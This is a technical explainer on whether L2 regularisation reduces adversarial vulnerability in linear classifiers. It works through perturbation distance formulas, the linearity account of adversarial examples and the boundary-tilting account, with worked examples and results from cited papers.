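# Can L2 regularisation cure adversarial vulnerability in linear models?

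## Linear classifiers, adversarial examples and the L2 penalty

A linear classifier multiplies each of an input's features by a fixed weight, adds up the products and uses the sign of the total to assign the input to one of two classes. Logistic regression and the linear support vector machine (SVM) are the two common kinds. Such a classifier can be right about nearly all ordinary inputs and still fail on adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to make it fail. L2 regularisation is a standard addition to training that discourages large weights. Engineers use it mainly to reduce overfitting, in which a model learns chance patterns in the training data, and researchers have disagreed over whether it also protects against adversarial examples.

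Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed adversarial vulnerability to linearity. They argued that a linear model can have adversarial examples if its inputs have enough features, so overfitting is not needed to explain them. Tanay and Griffin (2018), in *A New Angle on L2 Regularization*, replied that adversarial examples exist when the class boundary lies close to the data. In their account, overfitting tilts the boundary towards the data, and enough L2 regularisation prevents this. Comparing these explanations requires some notation, two loss functions and a distance formula.

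### The classifier and its training

Write x for an input, a list of d numbers such as pixel brightnesses, and y for its true class, either +1 or −1. A linear classifier has a weight vector w and a bias b. It computes the score

s(x) = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + b

and predicts +1 if the score is positive, −1 if it is negative. The points with a score of exactly zero form the decision boundary, which is a line when there are two features, a plane when there are three and a hyperplane beyond that. The vector w stands perpendicular to it.

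An example's margin is its signed distance from the boundary, y·s(x)/‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the Euclidean length of w. The margin is positive when the classifier labels the example correctly. The score margin, y·s(x), is the margin multiplied by ‖w‖. Data are separable if some linear classifier labels every example correctly.

Training means choosing w and b to make a loss small. The number of errors would be the natural loss, but it is flat almost everywhere and so gives gradient descent no slope to follow. The usual substitutes are functions of the score margin, here m:

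logistic loss: ln(1 + e^(−m))

hinge loss: max(0, 1 − m)

Logistic regression uses the logistic loss (also called log-loss or softplus) and the SVM uses the hinge loss. An example on the boundary, with m = 0, has a logistic loss of 0.69 and a hinge loss of 1. At m = 2 the losses are 0.13 and 0, and at m = −2 they are 2.13 and 3. Both losses are positive even for correct predictions if they lie close to the boundary. The hinge loss reaches zero at m = 1, while the logistic loss keeps shrinking as m grows but never reaches zero. On separable data, the logistic loss alone therefore has no minimum, because doubling w and b in any classifier that makes no errors lowers the loss on every example.

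An L2 penalty removes that difficulty. Training now minimises

Σᵢ loss(yᵢ s(xᵢ)) + λ‖w‖²

where the penalty strength λ sets the price of large weights. Statisticians call this ridge regularisation. Under plain gradient descent with step size η, the penalty multiplies w by 1 − 2ηλ at every step, which is why neural-network researchers call it weight decay. The bias usually stays outside the penalty. scikit-learn's *Linear Models*, part of the user guide to a widely used Python library, labels penalising it "bad" and lists one solver that does so. The textbook Dive into Deep Learning describes the same habit for the output layers of neural networks.

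Practitioners fit w and b on training data, choose settings such as λ on separate validation data, and measure the final error rate on test data that neither step has used.

### The penalty as a prior

Logistic regression also gives a probability for each class, P(y | x) = 1/(1 + e^(−y s(x))), and the logistic loss is minus the logarithm of this probability. That opens the way to a Bayesian reading. Suppose that each weight has a Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance σ². Maximum a posteriori (MAP) fitting picks the weights that are most probable given the data:

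p(w | data) ∝ p(data | w) · p(w)

−ln p(w | data) = Σᵢ ln(1 + e^(−yᵢ s(xᵢ))) + ‖w‖²/(2σ²) + constant

λ = 1/(2σ²), and so σ² = 1/(2λ)

Narrowing the prior therefore has the same effect on the optimisation as strengthening the penalty. This derivation is standard. *Probabilistic models for logistic regression* gives it with τ² in place of σ², and course notes from the University of Edinburgh call the MAP description a common one. The derivation covers only the single most probable weight vector, whereas a full Bayesian treatment would average predictions over many plausible vectors and so produce a different classifier. The equivalence also does not extend exactly to the SVM, because the hinge loss is not the negative logarithm of any properly normalised probability.

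Software and papers scale the L2 penalty differently. In scikit-learn's logistic regression, the user sets C, the inverse of regularisation strength. The penalty ‖w‖²/(2C) is added to a summed loss, so C equals the prior variance. The SVM objective in scikit-learn's *Support Vector Machines* is ½‖w‖² + C Σ hinge loss, and dividing it by C gives the same penalty term. According to scikit-learn's *LogisticRegression*, alpha = 1/C is replacing C in that class from version 1.10. Tanay and Griffin, among others, average the loss over the n training examples instead of summing it.

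| Training objective | λ for a summed loss | Prior variance σ² |
|---|---|---|
| Σ loss + λ‖w‖² | λ | 1/(2λ) |
| (1/n) Σ loss + μ‖w‖² | nμ | 1/(2nμ) |
| Logistic regression with C | 1/(2C) | C |
| Logistic regression with alpha | alpha/2 | 1/alpha |
| SVM with C | 1/(2C) | no exact equivalent |

The default C = 1 therefore means λ = 0.5 and a prior variance of 1. With 6,000 training images, a penalty multiplier of 0.001 with an averaged loss corresponds to λ = 6 with a summed loss. The effect of λ also depends on the units of the features. If pixel values run from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, the weights that give the same scores are 255 times smaller, so a given λ has 1/65,025 of the effect. Comparing values of λ from different experiments therefore requires checking both whether the loss is summed or averaged and how the features are scaled.

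### The smallest change that reaches the boundary

Goodfellow and colleagues define adversarial examples as inputs with small but intentionally worst-case perturbations, which lead a model to a confident wrong answer. To make "small" precise, let the attacker add a perturbation δ to x, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, where ε is the perturbation budget. Three ways of measuring δ are common:

- The L2 norm, ‖δ‖₂ = √(Σ δᵢ²), is ordinary distance.
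- The L∞ norm, ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|, is the largest change to any one feature.
- The L1 norm, ‖δ‖₁ = Σ |δᵢ|, is the total change.

The measured size of a perturbation depends heavily on the choice of norm. Changing every pixel of a 784-pixel digit image by 0.1 gives an L∞ norm of 0.1, an L2 norm of 2.8 and an L1 norm of 78.4. The norm also affects how an attack is distributed across the image. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) shows image perturbations that spread over all the pixels under L∞ and concentrate on a few of them as the norm approaches L1.

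For a linear classifier, the smallest successful perturbation has an exact formula. A perturbation δ moves the input x to the boundary when w·(x + δ) + b = 0, or equivalently w·δ = −s(x). Whether an attacker can reach the boundary therefore depends on how large |w·δ| can get within a given limit on the size of δ.

An L2 attacker does best by moving straight along w, since by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality |w·δ| is at most ‖w‖₂‖δ‖₂, with equality when δ is parallel to w. An L∞ attacker may change every feature by the full budget, and does best by choosing each sign to push the score the same way, which gives |w·δ| = ‖w‖₁‖δ‖∞. An L1 attacker spends everything on the feature with the largest weight. Dividing the required change by the best rate gives the distances that Franceschi and colleagues prove:

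L2 attacker: |w·x + b| / ‖w‖₂

L∞ attacker: |w·x + b| / ‖w‖₁

L1 attacker: |w·x + b| / ‖w‖∞

The norm in the denominator is the dual of the attacker's norm, meaning the largest value that w·δ can take when δ has size 1. For L∞, their proof can be pictured as growing a cube around x until it touches the boundary. The cube touches at a corner, where every feature has changed by the same amount.

A linear classifier with weights w = (3, 4) and bias b = −5 gives the point x = (2, 1), of class +1, a score of 6 + 4 − 5 = 5. Since ‖w‖₂ = 5, the L2 distance from x to the decision boundary is 1, and the perturbation (−0.6, −0.8) moves the point to (1.4, 0.2), where the score is zero. Since ‖w‖₁ = 7, an L∞ attacker needs to lower each feature by only 5/7, or about 0.71, to reach the boundary. Since ‖w‖∞ = 4, an L1 attacker can reach it by lowering the second feature alone by 1.25. A slightly larger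 perturbation in any of these cases changes the prediction.

An attacker who wants the classifier to be as confident in the wrong answer as it was in the right one needs exactly twice the perturbation that reaches the decision boundary. The resulting point is the "mirror image" of x, which Tanay and Griffin focus on. In the example, it is (0.8, −0.6), with a score of −5.

### Rescaling the weights changes no distance

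Multiplying w and b by the same positive constant scales the score and every norm of w by that constant, so the constant cancels in all three distances.

| w and b | Score of x | ‖w‖₂² | Logistic loss | Probability of class +1 | L2 distance | L∞ distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.4), −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.474 | 0.622 | 1 | 0.71 |
| (3, 4), −5 | 5 | 25 | 0.0067 | 0.993 | 1 | 0.71 |
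| (30, 40), −50 | 50 | 2,500 | 2 × 10⁻²² | almost exactly 1 | 1 | 0.71 |

The penalty term differs by a factor of 10,000 between the first and last rows, and the prediction goes from uncertain to nearly certain. The boundary is the same line in every row, so the same perturbations cross it. If an L2 penalty only shrank w and b in proportion, it would lower the classifier's confidence without making it any harder to fool. The penalty can help only by changing the direction of w or by shifting the boundary relative to the data.

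Shifting the boundary is a limited remedy because it moves the boundary closer to one class as it moves it away from the other. Suppose a second point, of class −1, lies at (0, 0), also at distance 1 from the boundary. Raising b from −5 to −2.5 increases the first point's L2 distance to 1.5 but reduces the second's to 0.5. Rotating the boundary can increase both distances. With w = (2, 1) and b = −2.5, each point is at an L2 distance of 1.12, half the distance between them, and no line that separates the points can be farther from both.

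The L2 penalty favours this turn. If both classifiers are scaled so that each point has a score margin of 1, the weights are (0.6, 0.8) for the original direction and (0.8, 0.4) for the better one, with squared lengths of 1.00 and 0.80. At equal loss, the penalty is therefore lower for the boundary that lies further from the points. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (2021) gives the general result, from earlier work by Ben-Tal and colleagues. On separable data, the linear classifier that withstands the largest perturbation of every training point is the one with the widest margin. It is also the one with the smallest weights among those that keep every score margin at 1 or more. The size of the weights is measured in the dual of the attacker's norm, and the L2 norm is its own dual, so an L2 penalty matches an L2 attacker.

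Real training balances the loss on some examples against the loss on others, rather than holding a score margin fixed. λ changes this balance because the loss depends on the margin multiplied by ‖w‖. Tanay and Griffin show that, in the limit of a very strong penalty, w points along the line between the two class means.

### Three meanings of "cure"

In the strictest sense, a cure would leave no adversarial examples at all. No useful linear classifier can achieve this against an unlimited budget, since every input lies at a finite distance from the boundary. The only exceptions are trivial classifiers, in which w is zero or b is so large that the boundary lies beyond all possible inputs. These give every input the same label, so no attacker can change it. A cure can be impossible even when the budget is limited. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) proved in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness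 to adversarial perturbations* that when the means of the two classes are close together, any linear classifier with a low error rate must have low robustness. L2 regularisation therefore cannot make a linear classifier both accurate and robust on such data, whatever the value of λ.

A more modest cure would reduce the number of successful attacks at a fixed budget. The measure is the adversarial error, the error rate under attack, which for a linear classifier is the share of test examples with

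y(w·x + b) ≤ ε‖w‖*

where ‖w‖* is the dual norm. At ε = 0 this is essentially the clean error, the error rate on unaltered test data. Adversarial error counts examples that the classifier gets wrong before any attack, which stops a trivial classifier from passing as robust. It is the easiest of the three standards to test, as it requires only a norm, a budget and a test set.

The remaining standard accounts for perturbations that change the right answer. If an attacker turns a 3 into something that people read as an 8, a classifier that labels it "8" is correct. By this standard, a cure would leave only adversarial examples that humans would also find ambiguous.

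Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2025), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, define the distinction precisely for linear models. They assume that a linear rule with weights w⋆ generates the true labels, and call an attack consistent if it changes the classifier's prediction without changing the true score w⋆·x. The perturbation must then be perpendicular to w⋆, so the attacker can exploit only the component of w perpendicular to w⋆. If the true class in the example above depends only on the first feature, the attacker can change only the second, whose weight is 4, and the smallest successful L2 perturbation rises from 1 to 5/4. If w pointed along w⋆, no consistent attack would exist at any budget.

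With Gaussian inputs and true weights that vary continuously, finite data cannot produce perfect alignment. Even the best possible estimator has some error in its direction, which shrinks as the number of examples per feature grows but never vanishes, so some consistent attacks remain possible. Sparse or discrete true weights can behave differently, since enough data may recover them exactly. The definition of a consistent attack is also stricter than human judgement, because a perturbation can change the true score without changing the true label. The rate of label-preserving attacks therefore lies between the consistent error and the ordinary adversarial error.

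The evidence on how much this matters with real images comes from deep networks. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) describes a test on 2,629 CIFAR-10 photographs that a state-of-the-art robust network got wrong under attack. Three people labelled the attacked images and then the originals, and their average performance was 25% lower on the attacked versions. With the help of GPT-4's answers, the researchers judged 727 of the attacked images, more than a quarter, to be invalid because the attack had either added signs of another object or hidden the original one, so the official label was no longer a fair standard.

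## The linearity account: many small changes add up

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* starts from the limited precision of measurements. Digital images often store each pixel in 8 bits and so lose any detail finer than 1/255 of the brightness range. If two images differ by less than that at every pixel, a classifier has no good reason to treat them differently. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a linear classifier may still do so because it adds up all the small differences.

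### How far the score moves

An L∞ attacker with a budget of ε does best, as before, by changing every feature by the full budget. Matching the signs of the changes to those of the weights, δ = ε·sign(w), raises the score by

w·δ = ε‖w‖₁ = εmn

where n is the number of features and m is the average absolute weight. Reversing all the signs lowers the score by the same amount. The L∞ norm of the perturbation is ε however many features there are, but the shift can grow in proportion to n. With ε = 1/255 and m = 0.1, one pixel moves the score by 0.0004. The 784 pixels of a 28×28 image together move it by 0.31, and the 150,528 values of a 224×224 colour image would move it by 59 if m stayed the same.

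Random noise of the same size shifts the model's output much less, because most of its contributions cancel. If every pixel moves by ε in a random direction, the typical shift is ε‖w‖₂, or εm√n when all the weights have the same size m. In that equal-weight case, a deliberate perturbation shifts the output √n times as far, which is 28 times for a 28×28 image. In a linear example with 2,500 features from *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, random noise had to be at least 15 times larger than an adversarial perturbation to change the prediction.

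The best perturbation depends on w, not on the input, so one pattern of changes works against every example of a class. It should also work against other classifiers with similar weights. Goodfellow and colleagues used this to explain why adversarial examples made for one model often work against another. They attacked a deep network and gave the altered digits to softmax regression, the version of logistic regression for more than two classes. When both models were wrong, they predicted the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. The figure was 54.3% for a model that responds only near particular points in the input space.

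### Logistic regression on 3s and 7s

They tested a linear classifier directly on MNIST, a standard collection of 28×28 images of handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1. Their logistic regression model, trained to tell 3s from 7s, misclassified 1.6% of the unaltered test digits and 99% of the digits altered with an L∞ budget of 0.25. This attack is exact for logistic regression, meaning that no other perturbation within the budget does more damage. By the distance formula, 99% of the test digits were therefore either already on the wrong side of the boundary or within an L∞ distance of 0.25 of it.

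That budget is about 64 times the 1/255 that motivates the argument, and the changes are plainly visible. Goodfellow and colleagues defended the choice by arguing that MNIST pixels are nearly all either ink or blank, so a classifier should cope with changes of this size, as human readers do. The experiment therefore shows a large gap between the classifier and a human reader, but not that a linear classifier fails on changes too small to see.

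Goodfellow and colleagues wrote that a person would not readily connect the perturbation with the difference between a 3 and a 7. Tanay and Griffin (2016) also disputed this in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*. They pointed out that the weights resemble the average 3 minus the average 7, which is the weight vector of the nearest-centroid classifier, whose boundary perpendicularly bisects the line between the two class means. On that reading, the attack on this model partly consists of erasing one digit and drawing the other.

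### What the argument implies for an L2 penalty

An L2 penalty shrinks the weights, which reduces m and therefore the shift εmn. But if w and b shrink by the same factor, so does the score, and the attack works as well as before. The penalty can help only if it changes the direction of w or the position of the boundary relative to the data.

Some measures of vulnerability hide this. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) noted in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* that rescaling all the weights changes the loss, and so changes "adversarial damage" when researchers define it as the rise in loss under attack. For example, the earlier classifier with w = (3, 4) and b = −5 gives the point (2, 1) a score of 5. An L∞ attack with a budget of 1 lowers the score to −2 and raises the logistic loss by 2.12. If w and b are divided by 10, the same attack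 still flips the prediction but raises the loss by only 0.32.

Experiments on neural networks show a similar split between confidence and accuracy. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) tested fully connected networks trained on MNIST with different amounts of L2 weight decay, on the hypothesis that smaller coefficients would weaken the effect of linearity. The networks' accuracy under attack did not establish that linearity caused the errors, but their confidence in their answers varied clearly with the weight decay.

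Goodfellow and colleagues discussed L1 weight decay, which penalises ‖w‖₁ instead of ‖w‖₂². They considered it more pessimistic than training on adversarial examples, because the penalty remains even when the classifier already has a good margin. In the first layer of a deep network, even an L1 coefficient of 0.0025 was too large and left the training error above 5%. Smaller coefficients let training succeed but "conferred no regularization benefit", by which they meant no improvement on clean test data. They reported no experiment with an L2 penalty on a linear model, so their paper is weak evidence about whether L2 regularisation works there.

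The summary of "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" says that linear models "lack the capacity to resist adversarial perturbation". The paper's reason is that a linear model cannot keep its output constant around each training point while giving different outputs at different points. This is true of the score, but the predicted class is constant on each side of the decision boundary, so a linear classifier resists any perturbation smaller than the example's distance from that boundary.

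### Whether the score keeps pace

Tanay and Griffin disputed that a shift of εmn implies vulnerability. They argued that the shift grows with n, but so does the score w·x, and the ratio between the two stays constant. To illustrate this, they enlarged the MNIST 3s and 7s from 28×28 to 200×200 pixels by linear interpolation, added a little noise to both versions and trained a linear SVM on each. They then looked for the L2 budget at which 99% of the test digits were misclassified.

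| Image size | Pixels | Clean error | L2 budget for 99% error | Budget ÷ image width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28×28 | 784 | 2.7% | 4.6 | 0.164 |
| 200×200 | 40,000 | 2.7% | 31 | 0.155 |

Dividing by the image width gives the root-mean-square change per pixel, which stayed nearly constant although the number of pixels rose 51-fold. The altered digits looked much the same at both sizes.

A simplified enlargement, in which each pixel becomes k identical copies, explains the result. An L2 penalty favours splitting the old weight equally among the copies, since this gives the same score with the smallest ‖w‖₂. Each new weight is wᵢ/k, so m falls as n rises. ‖w‖₁ and the L∞ distance to the boundary do not change. ‖w‖₂ falls by a factor of √k, so the L2 distance grows by √k, which for k = 51 is 7.1, the ratio of the two image widths. The penalty term falls by a factor of k, so enlarging the images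 weakens its influence on training unless λ is made k times larger.

Tanay and Griffin make their claim on the condition that the distributions of weights and pixel values stay the same as n grows. This condition is not quite sufficient, because the score grows in proportion to n only if the products wᵢxᵢ tend to have the same sign. If their signs are random, the products largely cancel and the score grows only as √n, but the attacker chooses the signs of the perturbation and can still shift the score in proportion to n. The outcome therefore depends on what the additional features contribute. In the following table, all weights have absolute value m, and c is the average amount by which a feature points towards the correct class.

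| Features | Typical score | Shift | Shift ÷ score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equally informative, or copies of one another | cmn | εmn | ε/c, constant |
| Individually weaker as n grows, with c = 3/√n | 3m√n | εmn | grows as √n |
| Values of 1, with random signs on the weights | about 0.8m√n | εmn | grows as √n |
| A few informative ones, the rest almost constant in the data | about constant | εmn | grows as n |

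Tanay and Griffin's toy problem belongs in the first row. Their images had 100×100 pixels, with random noise in the left half and solid black or solid white in the right half. A linear SVM gave the left half almost no weight and weighted the right half evenly. An attacker has to turn the right half mid-grey to reach the decision boundary, and at that point people cannot tell the class either. The classifier is linear and the images have 10,000 dimensions, but there are no adversarial examples in any useful sense.

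Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, analysed a case from the second row. One feature matches the label with probability p, for example 95%, and n others are weakly informative, each normally distributed with mean c·y and variance 1. Averaging the weak features gives a clean accuracy above 99% once c reaches 3/√n. An L∞ attacker who can change each feature by 2c can shift the means from c·y to −c·y, which reduces accuracy to below 1%. At c = 3/√n, the required change per feature is 0.6 with 100 weak features and 0.06 with 10,000, while the standard deviation of each feature stays at 1. The L2 distance from a class mean to the boundary is c√n = 3 in both cases, so adding features makes the attack easier under L∞ but not under L2.

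An L2 constraint does not help on these data. Tsipras and colleagues proved that for c of at least 4/√n, an SVM with ‖w‖₂ fixed at 1 and unlimited training data is also more than 99% accurate on clean inputs and less than 1% accurate under the same attack. A much stronger penalty would not help either. In the strong-penalty limit, w points along the line between the class means, which for p = 0.95 is the direction (0.9, c, …, c). With c = 4/√n and large n, the score margin has a mean of about 17 and a standard deviation of about 4, and the attack lowers it by about 32, so almost every input is misclassified. The weakness comes from the data. Tsipras and colleagues showed that with p = 0.95, no classifier of any kind that is 99% accurate on clean inputs can be more than 19% accurate under this attack. A classifier that used only the strong feature would be 95% accurate with or without the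 attack, provided the attack budget stayed below 1.

The last row of the table shows the full linear growth described in the original argument. A feature that barely varies in the data has almost no effect on ordinary scores, but an attacker can change it as easily as any other. Vilucchio and colleagues found a related pattern for Gaussian inputs and attacks that leave the true score unchanged. Of two classifiers equally well aligned with the true weights, the one whose remaining weight lies in directions of low variance is more vulnerable. This is close to the boundary tilting in Tanay and Griffin's rival account, which does not need many dimensions. They argued for it in 2018 using images described by just two numbers.

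### Larger images and deep networks

Deep networks do not behave like the linear SVM on enlarged digits. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues first corrected the predicted growth of the shift εmn from n to √n. Training usually starts from random weights with a variance of about 1/n, which keeps scores on the same scale whatever the input size, so the average weight m is proportional to 1/√n. To test whether this growth persists after training, they enlarged the CIFAR-10 photographs from 32 to 256 pixels per side by copying pixels, and trained a convolutional network at each size. Vulnerability still grew with √n, although clean accuracy did not change. Copying pixels adds no information, and a linear classifier with a suitably scaled penalty would have kept its L∞ distances, so they attributed the growth to the networks rather than the images. Training against stronger attacks weakened this growth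 and eventually removed it.

The most recent test, in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* (2026), used images with real detail instead of copies. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues shrank large images to four sizes between 64×64 and 400×400 and trained 16 deep networks on each dataset at each size. For the most robust network at each size, they measured the mean squared change per pixel needed to fool it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. Between the smallest and largest sizes, that figure fell by a factor of about 6 for photographs of food and more than 20 for AI-generated images sorted by generator. The same calculation for Tanay and Griffin's SVMs, at their 99% threshold, gives a fall from 0.027 to 0.024, a factor of only 1.1.

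Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the geometry of the data or the design of the networks is responsible. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) argued in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* that the data distribution matters more than the number of dimensions, which agrees with the linear cases above. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) lists linearity as one of several explanations for adversarial vulnerability in deep networks, along with others such as reliance on predictive patterns that people cannot perceive.

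### Random hyperplanes

Megyeri, Hegedűs and Jelasity (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness of Linear Models*, gave another reason to expect trouble in high dimensions. They considered a hyperplane through the origin whose n weights are each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and its distance from the point (1, …, 1):

|w₁ + … + w_n| / √n

The sum typically has a magnitude of about √n, so the expected distance stays bounded as n grows. The best hyperplane through the origin has equal weights and lies at a distance of √n.

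The proof uses the wrong variance for the weights. It uses 0.25, which is correct for a variable that takes the values 0 and 1, but the weights take the values −1 and +1, so their variance is 1. By the central limit theorem, the distance behaves like the absolute value of a standard normal variable, whose mean is √(2/π), or about 0.80, instead of 0.40. The proposition still holds. With 784 features, the distance is about 0.80 for the random hyperplane and 28 for the best one, and with 40,000 features the distances are about 0.80 and 200.

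The proposition describes a random hyperplane before any training, and trained classifiers behave differently. For any image with pixel values between 0 and 1, the root-mean-square distance to such a hyperplane is at most 1, whatever the image size. Tanay and Griffin's SVMs needed budgets of 4.6 and 31, which grew with the image width. In Megyeri and colleagues' penalty sweep on MNIST 3s and 7s, at sizes from 10×10 to 36×36, the average distance was almost proportional to √n, as expected for the best hyperplane but not for a random one. This result does not fit well with their suspicion that training has difficulty finding the best hyperplane, which they inferred was "very special". Training did have difficulty on their other dataset, two artificial Gaussian classes, when the dimension was high and the penalty was weak, because the loss had become extremely flat.

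Some of the random initial weights can also survive training. If a pixel is black in every training image, the gradient of the loss with respect to its weight is zero, so gradient descent without a penalty never changes that weight. The leftover weight does not affect clean accuracy as long as the pixel stays black, but an attacker can brighten the pixel to change the model's output. Under plain gradient descent, an L2 penalty shrinks the weight by a constant factor at every step until it is almost zero. The useful weights do not shrink to almost zero, so the direction of w changes.

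## How a stronger penalty turns the boundary

A leftover weight on a pixel that is always black is a small instance of what Tanay and Griffin call boundary tilting. Their account, published in 2016 and simplified in 2018, is the strongest case that L2 regularisation makes linear classifiers more robust. Real data occupy only a small part of the input space. Images of digits, for example, vary a great deal in some directions and hardly at all in others. A boundary that separates the classes also extends beyond the data, and it can tilt so far that it runs almost alongside them. Every image is then close to the boundary, but the shortest path to it follows a direction in which images hardly vary. Ordinary test images therefore do not reveal the problem, and random noise rarely does.

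### Mirror images and the deviation angle

A common way to demonstrate adversarial examples is to raise the budget until the classifier gets nearly every input wrong. Tanay and Griffin objected that this gives no rule for when a perturbation has become too large to count. They used the mirror image instead, which the classifier assigns to the opposite class with the same confidence:

x_m = x − 2·d(x)·ŵ

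Here ŵ = w/‖w‖ is the weight vector scaled to length 1, and d(x) = (w·x + b)/‖w‖ is the signed distance from x to the boundary. If the classifier has captured the real difference between 3s and 7s, reflecting a 3 in the boundary should produce a 7. Tanay and Griffin therefore count a linear classifier as free of adversarial examples only if this reflection turns each class exactly into the other.

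They also defined the deviation angle θ to measure how badly a classifier fails that condition, since real classes almost never meet it. It is the angle between the classifier's weight vector and that of the nearest-centroid classifier. Let i be the mean of class −1 and j the mean of class +1. Only the nearest-centroid classifier's boundary reflects i exactly onto j. For any other boundary through the midpoint between the means, i, j and the mirror image of i form a right-angled triangle whose longest side runs from i to j. The mirror image lies at a distance of ‖j − i‖cos θ from i and ‖j − i‖sin θ from j. At θ = 0, the mirror image of the average 3 is the average 7. As θ approaches a right angle, the mirror image approaches the average 3 itself, and a change too small to see turns a confident "3" into an equally confident "7".

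The same angle determines the average margin. Suppose that the two classes have equally many training examples, and write b′ for b/‖w‖. The average of y·d(x) over the training set is then

½(ŵ·j + b′) − ½(ŵ·i + b′) = ½ŵ·(j − i) = ½‖j − i‖cos θ

The bias cancels, so shifting the boundary does not change the average, which Tanay and Griffin call the adversarial distance. Misclassified examples count as negative distances, so examples far inside the wrong region lower the average. The distance between the means is fixed for a given training set, so training can change the adversarial distance only through θ. At θ = 60°, the adversarial distance is half its maximum, and at 87° it is about a twentieth.

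### Why tilting costs so little accuracy

Tanay and Griffin showed that a boundary can have a large deviation angle without making many errors on ordinary data, so validation may not expose it. Let u be the original direction of the weight vector and z a perpendicular direction in which the data have very little variance. Tilting the boundary means replacing u with cos α·u + sin α·z. The new score of an example is cos α times its old score plus a contribution from z. If the data do not vary along z at all, a suitable bias cancels that contribution, and every score shrinks by the factor cos α. No predicted label changes as long as α stays below a right angle, but an attacker can still move an input along z.

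With a small but non-zero variance, some labels do change. Tanay and Griffin derived how many for data that form a single normal cloud centred on the boundary, with variance v_u along u and v_z along z. If the tilt increases from α₁ to α₂, the share of examples that change sides is

(1/π)·[arctan(√(v_z/v_u)·tan α₂) − arctan(√(v_z/v_u)·tan α₁)]

The proof stretches the z axis until the cloud is circular, which replaces tan α with √(v_z/v_u)·tan α. Two lines through the centre of a circular cloud enclose a share of the points equal to the angle between them divided by π. In the paper's example, v_u = 1 and v_z = 10⁻⁶, and only 0.2% of the points change sides as the tilt rises from 9° to 81°. If u is the nearest-centroid direction, the average margin falls by a factor of 6.3 over the same range.

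The formula also gives the effect of tilts beyond their example. The following values start from no tilt and use the same two variances.

| Tilt | Share of labels that change | Average margin as a share of its maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 45° | 0.03% | 0.71 |
| 81° | 0.2% | 0.16 |
| 89° | 1.8% | 0.017 |
| 89.9° | 17% | 0.0017 |

Tanay and Griffin concluded that a tilted boundary can have adversarial examples of any strength while performing the same or almost the same. The last rows of the table show that, for a fixed non-zero variance, the most extreme tilts reduce accuracy, and only directions with still less variance avoid this loss. However, a normal cloud centred on the boundary is densest exactly where labels change, so two classes with a gap between them would usually lose less accuracy.

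### How ‖w‖ changes what the loss counts

So far, nothing explains why training would choose a tilted boundary or why a penalty on the length of w should affect its direction. Tanay and Griffin answered both questions in 2018 by treating ‖w‖ as a scale factor for the loss. The loss depends on the score margin, which is ‖w‖ times the margin d. When ‖w‖ is very large or very small, the hinge loss and the logistic loss both take a simple form:

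large ‖w‖: loss(‖w‖d) ≈ ‖w‖·max(−d, 0)

small ‖w‖: loss(‖w‖d) ≈ α − β‖w‖d

For the hinge loss, α = 1 and β = 1. For the logistic loss, α = ln 2 and β = ½. This α is unrelated to the tilt. The logistic loss of a single example shows the difference between the two regimes.

| ‖w‖ | Loss at d = −1 | Loss at d = 1 | Loss at d = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.0 | 0.00005 | 2 × 10⁻²² |
| 0.1 | 0.744 | 0.644 | 0.474 |

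With ‖w‖ = 10, correcting a misclassified example reduces the loss by about 10, while moving a correctly classified one from a distance of 1 to 5 reduces it by almost nothing. With ‖w‖ = 0.1, correcting the misclassified example reduces the loss by 0.10, and moving the correct one reduces it by 0.17. Every example then affects the boundary in proportion to its distance, whether or not the classifier gets it right.

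A weak penalty lets ‖w‖ grow, so training mainly reduces the total distance by which misclassified examples lie on the wrong side. That is close to reducing the number of training errors (on separable data, where no such examples remain, the limit is the widest-margin classifier instead). A strong penalty keeps ‖w‖ small, and for balanced classes the averaged loss plus a penalty μ‖w‖² becomes

α − ½β·w·(j − i) + μ‖w‖²

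Setting the gradient with respect to w to zero gives

w = β(j − i)/(4μ)

The penalty multiplier μ affects only the length of this weight vector. The vector points in the direction of the difference between the class means, so the deviation angle is zero and the average margin is the largest any linear classifier can achieve. This is how a penalty that depends only on the size of the weights rotates the boundary.

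For the SVM, the limit is exact over a whole range of penalties. *The Entire Regularization Path for the Support Vector Machine* (Hastie, Rosset and colleagues, 2004) derives an algorithm that follows the SVM solution through every value of the penalty strength λ. When the classes are equal in size, the algorithm starts from a λ so large that every example has a score margin below 1 and contributes to w with full weight. As λ falls, w grows without changing direction until the first examples reach a score margin of 1. When one class is larger, its examples cannot all count fully, because the contributions of the two classes must balance, and finding the initial direction takes a separate optimisation. In logistic regression with an unpenalised bias, the strong-penalty limit points along the difference between the means even when one class is larger, because the bias absorbs the difference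 in class sizes.

### What happens to the bias

The strong-penalty objective no longer contains the bias, so an SVM solver can put the boundary in the wrong place. Suppose the weights are so small that w·x lies between −0.01 and 0.01 for every image. With balanced classes, any bias between −0.99 and 0.99 then gives the same total hinge loss, because changing the bias lowers one class's loss by as much as it raises the other's. A solver may return b = 0.5, and the classifier will then assign every image to class +1. Tanay and Griffin saw this problem when they trained an SVM to tell 1s from 8s with λ = 10⁷. The boundary had the right direction but was so badly placed that the training and test errors were very high.

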